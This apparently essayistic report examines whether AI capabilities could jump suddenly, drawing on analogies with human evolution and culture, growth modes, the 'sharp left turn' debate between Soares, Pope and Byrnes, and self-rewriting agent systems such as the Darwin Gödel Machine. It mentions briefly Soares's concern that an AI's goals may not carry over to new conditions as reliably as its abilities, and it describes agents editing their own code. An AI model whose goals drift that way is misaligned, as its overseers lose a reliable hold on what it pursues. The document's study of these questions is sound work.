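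Ngo gives 45 percent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection did not reward cultural skills directly. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker. Ngo notes that other kinds of cooperation have overcome such obstacles, for example by starting among close relatives, so it would be surprising if a very valuable early form of culture had never done so. He gives the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other advanced abilities. In that case, an AI might also gain an important skill quickly once it had the abilities the skill depends on.

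Even if evolution did neglect something simple, AI researchers might too. Ngo recalls that many researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of early networks. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. A commenter in the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replied that simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans evolved. The commenter thought the more important question was whether people would fail to find the equivalent changes to AI.

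Christiano's argument is a good objection to inferring a leap in AI directly from the human one. A sharp rise in an ability that selection had ignored is weak evidence about how an ability that developers are already trying to improve will grow. But the argument does not show that AI progress will be smooth, because step 4 requires developers to recognise the valuable changes as well as want them. Ngo points out that people leave the details of modern AI systems to an automatic training process, which makes it easier for them to overlook something.

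### When culture took over from genes

Berglund (2020), in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*, argues that the leap in human abilities came from a change in how those abilities improved, not simply from crossing some level of individual intelligence. Human abilities first improved through biological evolution, and later mainly through culture, which preserved knowledge accurately from one generation to the next. On this view, AI would need a similar change of mechanism to make a similar leap. Berglund suggests this could come from an AI repeatedly improving its own code, or from very fast coordination among AI systems.

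Christiano and Berglund can both be right, because selection may have begun to favour cultural skills late, and those skills may then have created a faster way to improve. Yudkowsky also says that humans went from hand axes to nuclear power with the help of "cognitive tech" that needed no new brain and could therefore spread much faster than genes. Unlike Berglund, he gives most of the credit to the generality of the brain that made this possible.

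Unlike mutations, new techniques can arise on purpose as well as by accident, and, as Vinge pointed out, people can discard a bad idea without suffering its results. A new way of making a spear can pass to a neighbour in an afternoon, whereas a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 22,000 years to spread. Above all, some cultural inventions make further inventions easier. Writing preserves ideas that people would otherwise forget, and experimental methods help them tell good ideas from bad ones.

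A small model shows how better copying could start such a process. Let *K* be the number of techniques a society knows, *p* the share that each generation passes on, and *c* the number of new techniques it invents for each one it already has. Each generation multiplies *K* by *p* + *c*.

With *p* = 0.93 and *c* = 0.05, the factor is 0.98, so knowledge shrinks until little remains except what individuals can reinvent. If copying improves slightly, to *p* = 0.96, the factor becomes 1.01 and knowledge grows by 1 percent per generation. After 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, the society knows about 21,000 times as much, without any further change in its members' brains.

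The model leaves out population size and treats all techniques as equally valuable, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the threshold at *p* + *c* = 1 does not depend on them. A slight difference in how well two species copy could leave one with simple traditions while the other eventually has universities.

### Whether a one-time gain predicts another

The difference between humans and chimpanzees may come partly from greater individual intelligence and partly from a one-time gain when humans became able to accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky raises the problem of how much to attribute to each. The more of the difference that comes from the one-time gain, the less we can infer from it about what better brain design can achieve.

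It is hard to separate the contributions of better brains and accurate copying, because better brains probably enabled people to copy accurately. In the model, an improvement in copying that would barely affect scores on a test of individual ability produces a 21,000-fold difference in knowledge. Attributing that whole difference to superior reasoning would be misleading, but none of it would have arisen without the improvement in copying.

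A one-time gain should arguably be left out of any forecast. In the model, raising *p* to 1 would increase growth from 1 to 5 percent per generation, but copying could not improve after that. Computer programs already copy files without errors, and language models learn from human writing from the beginning, so they skip the long period without access to accumulated knowledge that the ancestors of humans went through. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) bases its case against a sudden jump in AI on this difference.

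The opposing argument is that people can call a gain "one-time" only in hindsight, and that there can be several such gains. Before language, an observer could have correctly described the first nervous systems as a gain that would never be repeated, but this would have been a poor reason to expect no more great changes, since language came later. An AI might have its own bottleneck, unrelated to copying, that a small improvement might remove.

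This reply leaves open the possibility of another leap but is little help in estimating its probability. The list of great transitions is short, covers billions of years and omits every small improvement that led nowhere. A forecast would have to identify the remaining bottleneck and explain why removing it should start a self-sustaining process. In the model, the obvious candidate is *c*, the rate of invention. Human inventions raised it through better tools and methods, while the brain stayed the same. A machine that could redesign itself might also raise *c* by improving the inventor, which is how Good's loop would work.

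### Chollet and Chiang on intelligence in civilisations

The AI researcher François Chollet drew the opposite lesson from human history in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. Florent Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argues that intelligence is always specific to a situation, and that a brain is one part of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in a civilisation that has been improving itself for a long time, and our environment, not our brains, currently limits our intelligence. He also argues that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, so their progress in practice is linear or S-shaped.

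The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *The New Yorker* in 2021. He thinks recursive self-improvement is a meaningful idea when it describes human civilisation as a whole. People born ten thousand years ago were as able to learn as people born today, he argues, but people today have inherited ten thousand years of technology, some of it cognitive. Arabic numerals, for example, make multiplication much easier than Roman numerals do, so people who use them calculate better without being any smarter. Chiang knows of no case of a person using such tools to become more intelligent and then inventing better ways of raising intelligence.

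Chollet accused believers in an intelligence explosion of treating intelligence as a kind of superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of humans from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also noted that AI can improve quickly without improving itself, as Go-playing programs were doing at the time.

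Chimpanzees raised by people are evidence that the brain, as well as the environment, limits intelligence. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised an infant chimpanzee named Viki in their home, much like a human child. After years of training she could say about four words. Vocal anatomy partly explains this, and later chimpanzees learned many more signs than Viki did words. But none learned mathematics or began to teach others complicated techniques, because their brains could not make full use of the human culture available to them.

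Chollet and Chiang have a stronger argument about the source of recent progress. Brains did not grow over the last 10,000 years, so something else must explain writing, science and industry. They also make a good case that an isolated genius would achieve little, but a machine would not have to start in isolation, because it could read what civilisation has already written.

Their inference from people to machines is weaker. Yudkowsky replies that humans have no experience of recursive self-improvement, because they have never had documented access to their own "source code" or been able to copy themselves and experiment on the copies. If people never had the means to redesign their brains, their failure to do so is not evidence that redesign would bring little, or that it would succeed.

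Yudkowsky takes the growth curve he infers from hominin evolution and "folds it in", so that a mind moves along it at a speed set by its own intelligence instead of by outside selection. From this he predicts that most such minds will either be too weak to find significant improvements and get stuck without outside help, or be strong enough to speed up rapidly. Only a narrow range of minds should improve slowly and steadily, and these would be moving towards rapid growth. The prediction assumes that the curve continues beyond the human level and that Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds.

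### Hanson's growth modes

In his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson studied the growth of the whole economy instead of individual minds. He fitted curves to estimates of world production over two million years and found three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes. Production doubled at a roughly constant rate within each mode, and each new mode was much faster than the one before.

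| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster |

Farming and industry began long after modern humans had evolved, so the two largest accelerations in economic history happened without better brains. This supports Berglund's view that new ways of accumulating knowledge can matter more than new brains. The evidence from the hunting mode is less clear, because brains grew considerably during that period.

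If another growth mode followed and were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson draws this conclusion only tentatively, and it is sensitive to the data. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is too short for recent decades, when the world economy grew about 3 percent a year and so doubled roughly every 23 years. Hanson later uses 15 years, which makes industry only about 60 times faster than farming, and the next mode would then double the economy every three weeks to three months. Two transitions are also very little evidence for a regular pattern, and the estimates for prehistoric times rest mostly on guesses about population.

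Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length in 2008. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises Hanson as saying that AI would arrive gradually, like farming or industry. Many people would invent and improve many technologies, each building on earlier ones, as the steam engine built on gears and the railway on the steam engine. "Gradually" here mainly means spread across the economy, since an economy that doubles every few weeks is changing extremely fast. Yudkowsky thinks that a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. The growth modes don't show which view is right, because they describe total production, and a sharp rise in the total could come from millions of firms or from one machine.

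### Genetic, cultural and cooperative improvement in AI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes three ways AI might improve itself. It likens each to a process that made humans more capable: genetic evolution, culture and cooperation.

The genetic route is to change an AI system's design, including its code, learning method and chips. The design determines how intelligent the system could become with ideal data and unlimited computing power, and how efficiently it uses the data and computing power it has.

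The cultural route, which they also call memetic, works through what AI systems produce. A proof, a piece of software or a record of reasoning can save another system from repeating the same work, and developers can use it to train the next generation. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning from games it had played against itself, while its basic design stayed the same.

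The cooperative route depends on specialisation. If each member of a group does what it is best at, the group needs fewer resources for the same work and can use what it saves to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book available. They think current groups of AI systems gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation, and they leave open whether the cooperative route will matter much.

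In recent history, human knowledge grew mostly through culture and cooperation because genetic evolution was so slow. The researchers argue that the equivalent of genetic change could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because AI systems can have quick and detailed access to their own design. By contrast, a person who discovers how a gene affects memory cannot rewrite that gene in every living brain.

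For AI, the genetic and cultural routes also overlap. A research paper is a cultural product, but one about how to build better AI can change the design of the next system. In the first 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, no cultural product changed the design of human brains in this way.

Cultural improvement could also be faster in AI. People have to compress what they know into speech or writing, and others have to reconstruct it. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's memory can be copied exactly, and that identical systems can share the adjustments they make while learning. In terms of the earlier model, machines would start with almost perfect copying and could pass on much more per generation.

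Cultural growth makes it hard to say when a machine has surpassed people, because people with better tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues therefore hold the tools fixed by requiring a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, they note, people could in theory match any machine by building a superintelligent one and asking it to solve the problem.

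Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might fade out fairly quickly or need rapidly growing resources to continue, and they do not predict that the genetic route will lead to an explosion. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for the results of large experiments and for factories to make new chips. A system with access to its own design would also have to work out how to improve it, just as someone with a complete, editable copy of a genome would have to work out which letters to change. Genewein and colleagues consider the difficulty of evaluating changes one of the most plausible practical barriers, because self-improvement could stall or go wrong if testing does not speed up along with design.

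## Training a neural network compared with evolving a brain

Developers of modern AI write a training program that adjusts a neural network until it performs well, instead of programming its abilities by hand, and they often cannot explain how the finished network works. Natural selection also produced brains without a designer, so many writers treat training as the machine version of evolution. If the comparison holds, AI abilities might rise suddenly during training, as human abilities once did.

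### Gradient descent and natural selection

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces error. If *θ* stands for all the weights and *L* for the error on a batch of examples, each step is

new *θ* = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*).

The gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and *η* sets the size of the step.

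Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, which multiplies the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16. With a learning rate *η* of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step raises *w* to 2.28 and cuts the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring *w* close to the correct value, 3.

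A mutation would move *w* up or down at random, which is only a modest handicap with a single weight. With a million weights, about half of all very small random changes still reduce the error, but a typical one reduces it less than a thousandth as much as a gradient descent step of the same length, because a random direction rarely lines up with the gradient.

Training also uses much more detailed feedback than evolution does. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an organism leaves, a single number that combines the effects of all its genes with luck. When a language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, its error is measured at every word, and training computes a gradient to find how each weight contributed to that error.

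Training usually adjusts one network at a time, so in the Price equation its gains come through the term for differences between parent and offspring, as they would for Good's self-designing machine. But gradient descent uses the same formula at every step, however capable the network has become. AlphaZero is a partial exception, because a stronger player generates better games for its own training.

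Evolution and training also differ in how much they pass on. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) notes that the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion connections between neurons. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.) Byrnes acknowledges that the number of connections overstates how much a brain stores, but he still concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. Each child has to learn it again, whereas each training step starts with all the weights left by the previous step.

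A neural network trained on one task and then only on another usually loses the first skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The gradient measures error only on the new examples, so training can overwrite the weights that the old task needed. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, notes that networks can learn both tasks if they train on them together, so lack of capacity is not the cause. Mixing old examples into the new training also helps, but Erden objects that a system that learned for years would have to keep retraining on an ever-growing set of old examples.

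### Two ways to match evolution with AI development

The usual analogy compares gradient descent to natural selection. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code engineers write, which makes gradient descent the equivalent of learning during a lifetime.

| Human case | Usual analogy | Byrnes's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers' design work, perhaps with automatic tuning of a few settings |
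| Genome | The network's weights | The code for the network and its training |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the finished network learns while in use | Gradient descent |

Byrnes rejects the usual analogy because he thinks people are unlikely to use an automated search to design a learning algorithm from scratch, which is how evolution produced the brain's. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of flying machines. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves, using automated search at most to adjust some of the settings.

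Byrnes also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search works best for programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, tend to rest on a few general principles but can take weeks to run on expensive computers. If each candidate needed a month of learning before anyone could judge it, a search could complete only 120 rounds in ten years, compared with the few hundred thousand generations of the hominin lineage. Byrnes argues that engineers would study each result and work out what to change rather than wait for such a search.

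The search might also find a good algorithm in a very inefficient form. For example, a network that mostly multiplies tables of numbers might end up with a clumsy imitation of the memory already in the computer's chips. An engineer who understood what the algorithm needed would use that memory directly, and Byrnes expects the designed version to run faster, possibly by orders of magnitude.

Byrnes's argument is weakest where a search produces a system that starts with extensive knowledge and can also add to it. He concedes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, partly fits this description. People designed its training algorithm, but gradient descent produced its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The usual analogy therefore remains relevant to language models, even if engineers design the rest.

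### The sharp left turn

Under the usual analogy, human history suggests that a trained system's abilities could suddenly start growing much faster. Natural selection slowly produced brains that could learn within a lifetime, and people then went from stone tools to spacecraft while selection hardly changed their brains. Gradient descent might likewise produce a network that learns by itself, and that network might gain abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them.

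Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, calls such a transition a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it probably would not need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution first selecting them for rocket engineering. Soares also uses the analogy with evolution to argue that an AI's goals would not carry over to new conditions as reliably as its abilities.

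Soares argues that the jump is broad because a system can learn many of the same lessons about how to think accurately from different tasks, so training on enough tasks should push it towards general competence. This does not require recursive self-improvement. He points out that humans far outperform other animals even though they cannot understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them.

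Soares's evidence that the change would be sudden is the one known case of evolved general intelligence, in which humans abruptly raised the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 300,000 years before anyone flew. Measurements of airspeed would have shown nothing unusual for more than 99.9 percent of that time. He mentions the objection that culture produced the jump but chooses not to argue it.

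### Pope's reply

Pope builds his reply on that objection. He accepts that humans went through a sharp left turn and attributes it to a flaw in how evolution used learning. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation, slightly changed by selection. Animals learned an enormous amount, but none of it accumulated until human culture began to preserve part of it.

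Pope estimates this waste by assuming that a brain makes two small adjustments per second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments, while selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. The estimate treats one adjustment in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. But even if it were worth only a thousandth as much, culture would be more than 100 times faster.

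To set up a similar jump, AI developers would have to waste learning on a similar scale. They would train a system from scratch for billions of steps, delete it, and make one small change to the design before training the next. Pope compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars would not be evidence about the safety of other carmakers' cars.

Pope argues that the most effective known way to turn a given amount of computing power into abilities is to train one large model in a single run, with each step building on the last, rather than divide the power among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Some researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer level. In one such method, model-agnostic meta-learning, the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer level, far less than a billion times as much. A later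 method performed about as well without almost all of the inner level's computation.

Developers do discard earlier training when they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses many times more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one-ninth as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would be like training the newest model with about 11 percent more computing power.

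Pope does not rule out very fast progress, which could come from AI systems contributing to AI research or seeking out new training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people do. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also considers AI research by AI a different mechanism from the one behind the human jump, since people have never been able to change the architecture of their own brains.

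Pope's account explains the start of cumulative culture well, but later accelerations less well. Hanson's farming and industrial growth modes both began long after people had learned to pass on knowledge. Writing and printing further reduced the loss of knowledge, but industry also depended on new ways of testing ideas and using energy. The absence of one bottleneck in AI training is therefore a good reason to reject a direct extrapolation from human evolution, but a weaker reason to expect no sudden acceleration at all.

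### Whether passing on ideas is enough

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach detailed lessons about it, but argues that Pope has explained only part of how human knowledge grows. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also select the better ones and build on them. Pope sees no great obstacle left to remove because language models already take in vast quantities of human ideas. Byrnes thinks a system that could take in ideas but not judge them would accumulate nonsense.

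In one thought experiment, mathematicians are locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they had no new data and nobody checked their work. They could tell which ideas made sense together, and this judgement improves with practice. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Software that checks formal proofs can similarly verify results in mathematics, but law, business and military strategy have no equivalent check.

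An AI that acquired good judgement in every field could keep extending its knowledge, and Byrnes thinks this could be a sharp change even though the transmission of ideas was already excellent. In January 2025, he believed that no publicly available model had the full combination to a significant degree, though unreleased ones might be developing it. He expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

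OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, provides some evidence about how far judgement learned on one kind of problem transfers to others. As Byrnes understands it, developers trained such models on problems with known answers, and the models then did better on new problems in science and mathematics. He had also heard that the first models of this type became slightly worse at poetry. If that hearsay is right, what they learned carried over to similar problems but not to everything.

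Byrnes and Pope also disagree about how much the need for new data limits progress. Pope expects that an AI could not get far in a new field without gathering data from it. Byrnes answers that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they understand what to measure and what the results mean. He adds that published papers already contain a lot of poorly analysed data. Better judgement could therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments an AI needs, but it would still need some.

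Byrnes considers the objection that human judgement is not very good either, since philosophy, economics and other fields without clear tests seem to make little progress. He thinks the objection has some truth but is overstated. It is a problem for the broadest version of his argument, because if people need outside tests to make steady progress in these fields, an AI with similar judgement might need them too.

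A system whose judgement improved with practice would get better at choosing which changes to keep, even if the source of the changes stayed the same. Natural selection does not get better at filtering out bad mutations in this way.

### A jump from a new kind of learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different, "brain-like" kind of AI will arrive suddenly. He expects this even though people would design its learning algorithm instead of evolving it. The algorithm would share some principles with that of the human cortex.

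Byrnes infers from the brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. The cortex has a fairly uniform structure, the instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and brains with this same design have learned farming, science and rocketry. He guesses that a human-level system could train from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The system would not have to redesign itself, because the new algorithm would already be so much better than the old ones.

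The brain is proof that a very efficient learning algorithm can exist, but not that people will find it easily or that the last part of the work will be short. Byrnes reports that decades of research and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex works, but replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go undiscovered for a long time. That makes a late discovery plausible, though the figure of 30 person-years is a guess about an algorithm nobody has found.

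### What language models keep after training

Deployed language models lose some of what they learn, much as Pope's animals do. A model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. This in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user who tells a model that it did a good job, which has no effect on its weights. When the conversation ends, the model returns to its earlier state, which also protects it from users who might try to teach it something harmful.

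According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), no leading model could yet store lasting lessons in its weights while in use. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A context of 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments) holds about as much text as a 300-page book. To make lessons last longer, developers store them outside the network. A program may summarise past conversations, search files for relevant passages, or give a coding system a page of instructions at the start of each session.

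*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that outside memory may be enough for most purposes. Byrnes doubts this and defends his view in the discussion of his essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He predicts that if developers removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text and then put several textbooks on the subject into its context, the model could not build on what the books contain.

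Byrnes bases his argument on the fixed number of layers that a language model passes text through to produce each token. Each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so understanding the later ones may take more steps than there are layers. A student solves this problem by changing her brain as she reads. The model can write notes, but Byrnes regards them as another textbook, which the unchanged network must interpret from the beginning.

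A commenter replied that the notes can carry conclusions from one pass to the next. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, later passes can start from that explanation, and further training could teach the model to write notes it can use easily. Nobody has run Byrnes's test, but the commenter agreed that current models would fail it and thought that larger ones might pass.

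Some researchers are trying to build models whose weights change during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a system from Google Research with a memory module that adjusts its weights in response to surprising input. After extra training, Titans answered over 90 percent of questions correctly on a test in which the relevant facts were scattered through a million tokens.

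A successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost the first language once they were given the second. A model with three levels of Hope's memory did nearly as well as one that learned only a single language.

These results come from small models, the largest with about 8 billion weights, and it is unclear whether the methods would work at the scale of leading systems. The methods would also be expensive to offer to the public. A company can now serve many users at once with one set of weights, but a model that learned from each user would need a separate set for each.

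If lasting learning became practical, it would remove a loss similar to the one Pope describes. The effect would probably be smaller than in human evolution, because language models already start with much of humanity's written knowledge and their notes can survive. But thousands of copies could learn in different workplaces and pool the results, which animals never could. The gain would depend on how much useful knowledge the copies found that was not in their training text.

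### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Training has often produced predictable gains. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, released in 2023, it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope cites this as evidence that developers are not missing huge improvements.

This kind of predictability applies to larger versions of one design. Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison between transformers, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The two had different curves relating computing power to performance, so a smooth curve for transformers cannot rule out a jump to some better design.

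Steady progress on one measure can also produce sudden progress on another. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent accuracy it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent accuracy it succeeds in 90 percent. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see the system go from almost useless to reliable, even though gradient descent had improved it gradually.

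A sudden rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence for the kind of sharp left turn that human history suggests. Stronger evidence would be a system that kept gaining abilities after its developers stopped training it, and still had them the next time they started it.

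## Programs that rewrite their own code under selection

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but the program around the model can change. A coding agent, for example, combines a language model with ordinary code that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and controls when it retries. If the agent edits this code, any improvement remains the next time it starts. Several research groups have built agents that edit their own code. Many of these systems combine self-modification with a form of selection by testing a large number of edited versions and building on the better ones.

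### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code. It starts with a formal definition of success, a set of axioms describing its hardware, code and surroundings, and a procedure that searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that making a particular change now would produce more expected success than continuing to search. Because further searching might find a better change, this rule prevents the machine from making a small improvement that would block a larger one.

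*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that a Gödel machine may change any of its software, even its proof searcher. It could therefore become better at finding improvements, as Good's argument requires. If its axioms are correct, it also never makes a change with a worse expected result than keeping its current code.

The design has remained theoretical because useful proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. Though it seems bound to help, the tool might confuse the agent, depending on the underlying model's training and what else the agent is doing. Nobody has axioms from which to derive whether the tool would help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that, even in principle, no general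 procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and their colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, begins with one simple coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. A round has five steps:

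1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising children get a further 140 on the harder of the two test sets.
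5. The child joins the archive if it still works and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Selection happens mainly in the choice of parents. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it as a parent. Even a childless agent that solves 20 percent has a weight of 0.05. Owls remove pale mice from the population, whereas a weak agent stays in the archive and may become a parent much later.

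The researchers ran 80 rounds, each producing one child. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. A leading open-source agent that people had designed for the same Claude model solved 51 percent of the same tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

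The successful edits were mostly sensible engineering. They let the agents view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. They also let the agents make several attempts at a problem and use a model to choose the best one. One edit made the agent reject its solution and try again if the solution was empty or changed only the test files.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The archive kept both, so later agents could build on them. In a large animal population, by contrast, a harmful mutation nearly always disappears before anything can build on it.

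### How much self-modification added

Selection could have produced these gains even if the agents had never become better at editing code. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which the starting agent wrote every change, however good the agents in the archive had become. This version chose parents and tested children in the same way as the original. They also tried a version without an archive, in which each working child replaced its parent, and one that always chose the best agent as the parent.

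| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the improver fixed, the SWE-bench score still rose 19 points, and self-modification added another 11. Self-modification accounts for about 37 percent of the full system's gain on SWE-bench and 42 percent on Polyglot. The fixed improver's gains came early and then tapered off. The fixed improver also produced fewer children that could still edit code, 26 out of 80 compared with 41 for the full system. This suggests that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents.

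The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so the difference between 38 and 28 percent is five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with little variation, but the paper gives only one score for the fixed improver. The full system also cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench, at $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the fixed improver. Better agents tend to use more computing power per task, so some of the advantage may come from spending more on each edit. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same budget, although extra rounds might not have helped the fixed improver much.

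The archive mattered even more than self-modification. Without it, agents that rewrote themselves gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad edit made all later edits harder. The version without an archive is the closest to the chain Good imagined, in which each machine designs the next. A more capable designer might make fewer bad edits, but in these experiments self-modification helped little without a way to recover from them.

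### What the agents could not change

The agents could edit only their own code. The language models, the tests, the rule for choosing parents and the instructions to o1 stayed the same. In principle, an agent could rewrite the program that trains its model, but the researchers did not try this because training is expensive.

The fixed model limits what better code can achieve. When the researchers ran the best SWE-bench agent on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50 to 59.5 percent. The starting agent scored 19 percent on the newer model, no better than on the older one, so the edits had made the stronger model more useful.

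The edits from the Polyglot experiment carried over less well. The agents in that experiment ran on OpenAI's o3-mini during the tests. When the researchers moved the best agent to the two Claude models, it scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent on each. The small difference suggests that many of the edits compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, although the paper cites the result as evidence that the improvements are general.

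*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that if the model, the tests and all other outside information stay fixed, a single unchanging program could in principle simulate the entire process of self-rewriting, even if the number of rewrites is unlimited. Rewriting can help a system find solutions much sooner, but it does not expand the set of problems that computation can solve with those resources.

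### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, affects the language model as well as the code around it. People give AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic way to score new versions. Google's Gemini models propose edits, AlphaEvolve runs and scores the edited programs, and the best ones become examples for the next proposals. Genewein and colleagues mention faster methods of matrix multiplication and improved chip circuits among its results.

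One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the code used to train Gemini. Training involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the code divides into smaller blocks that fit on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing them. According to Google DeepMind, this made the multiplication 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for similar work.

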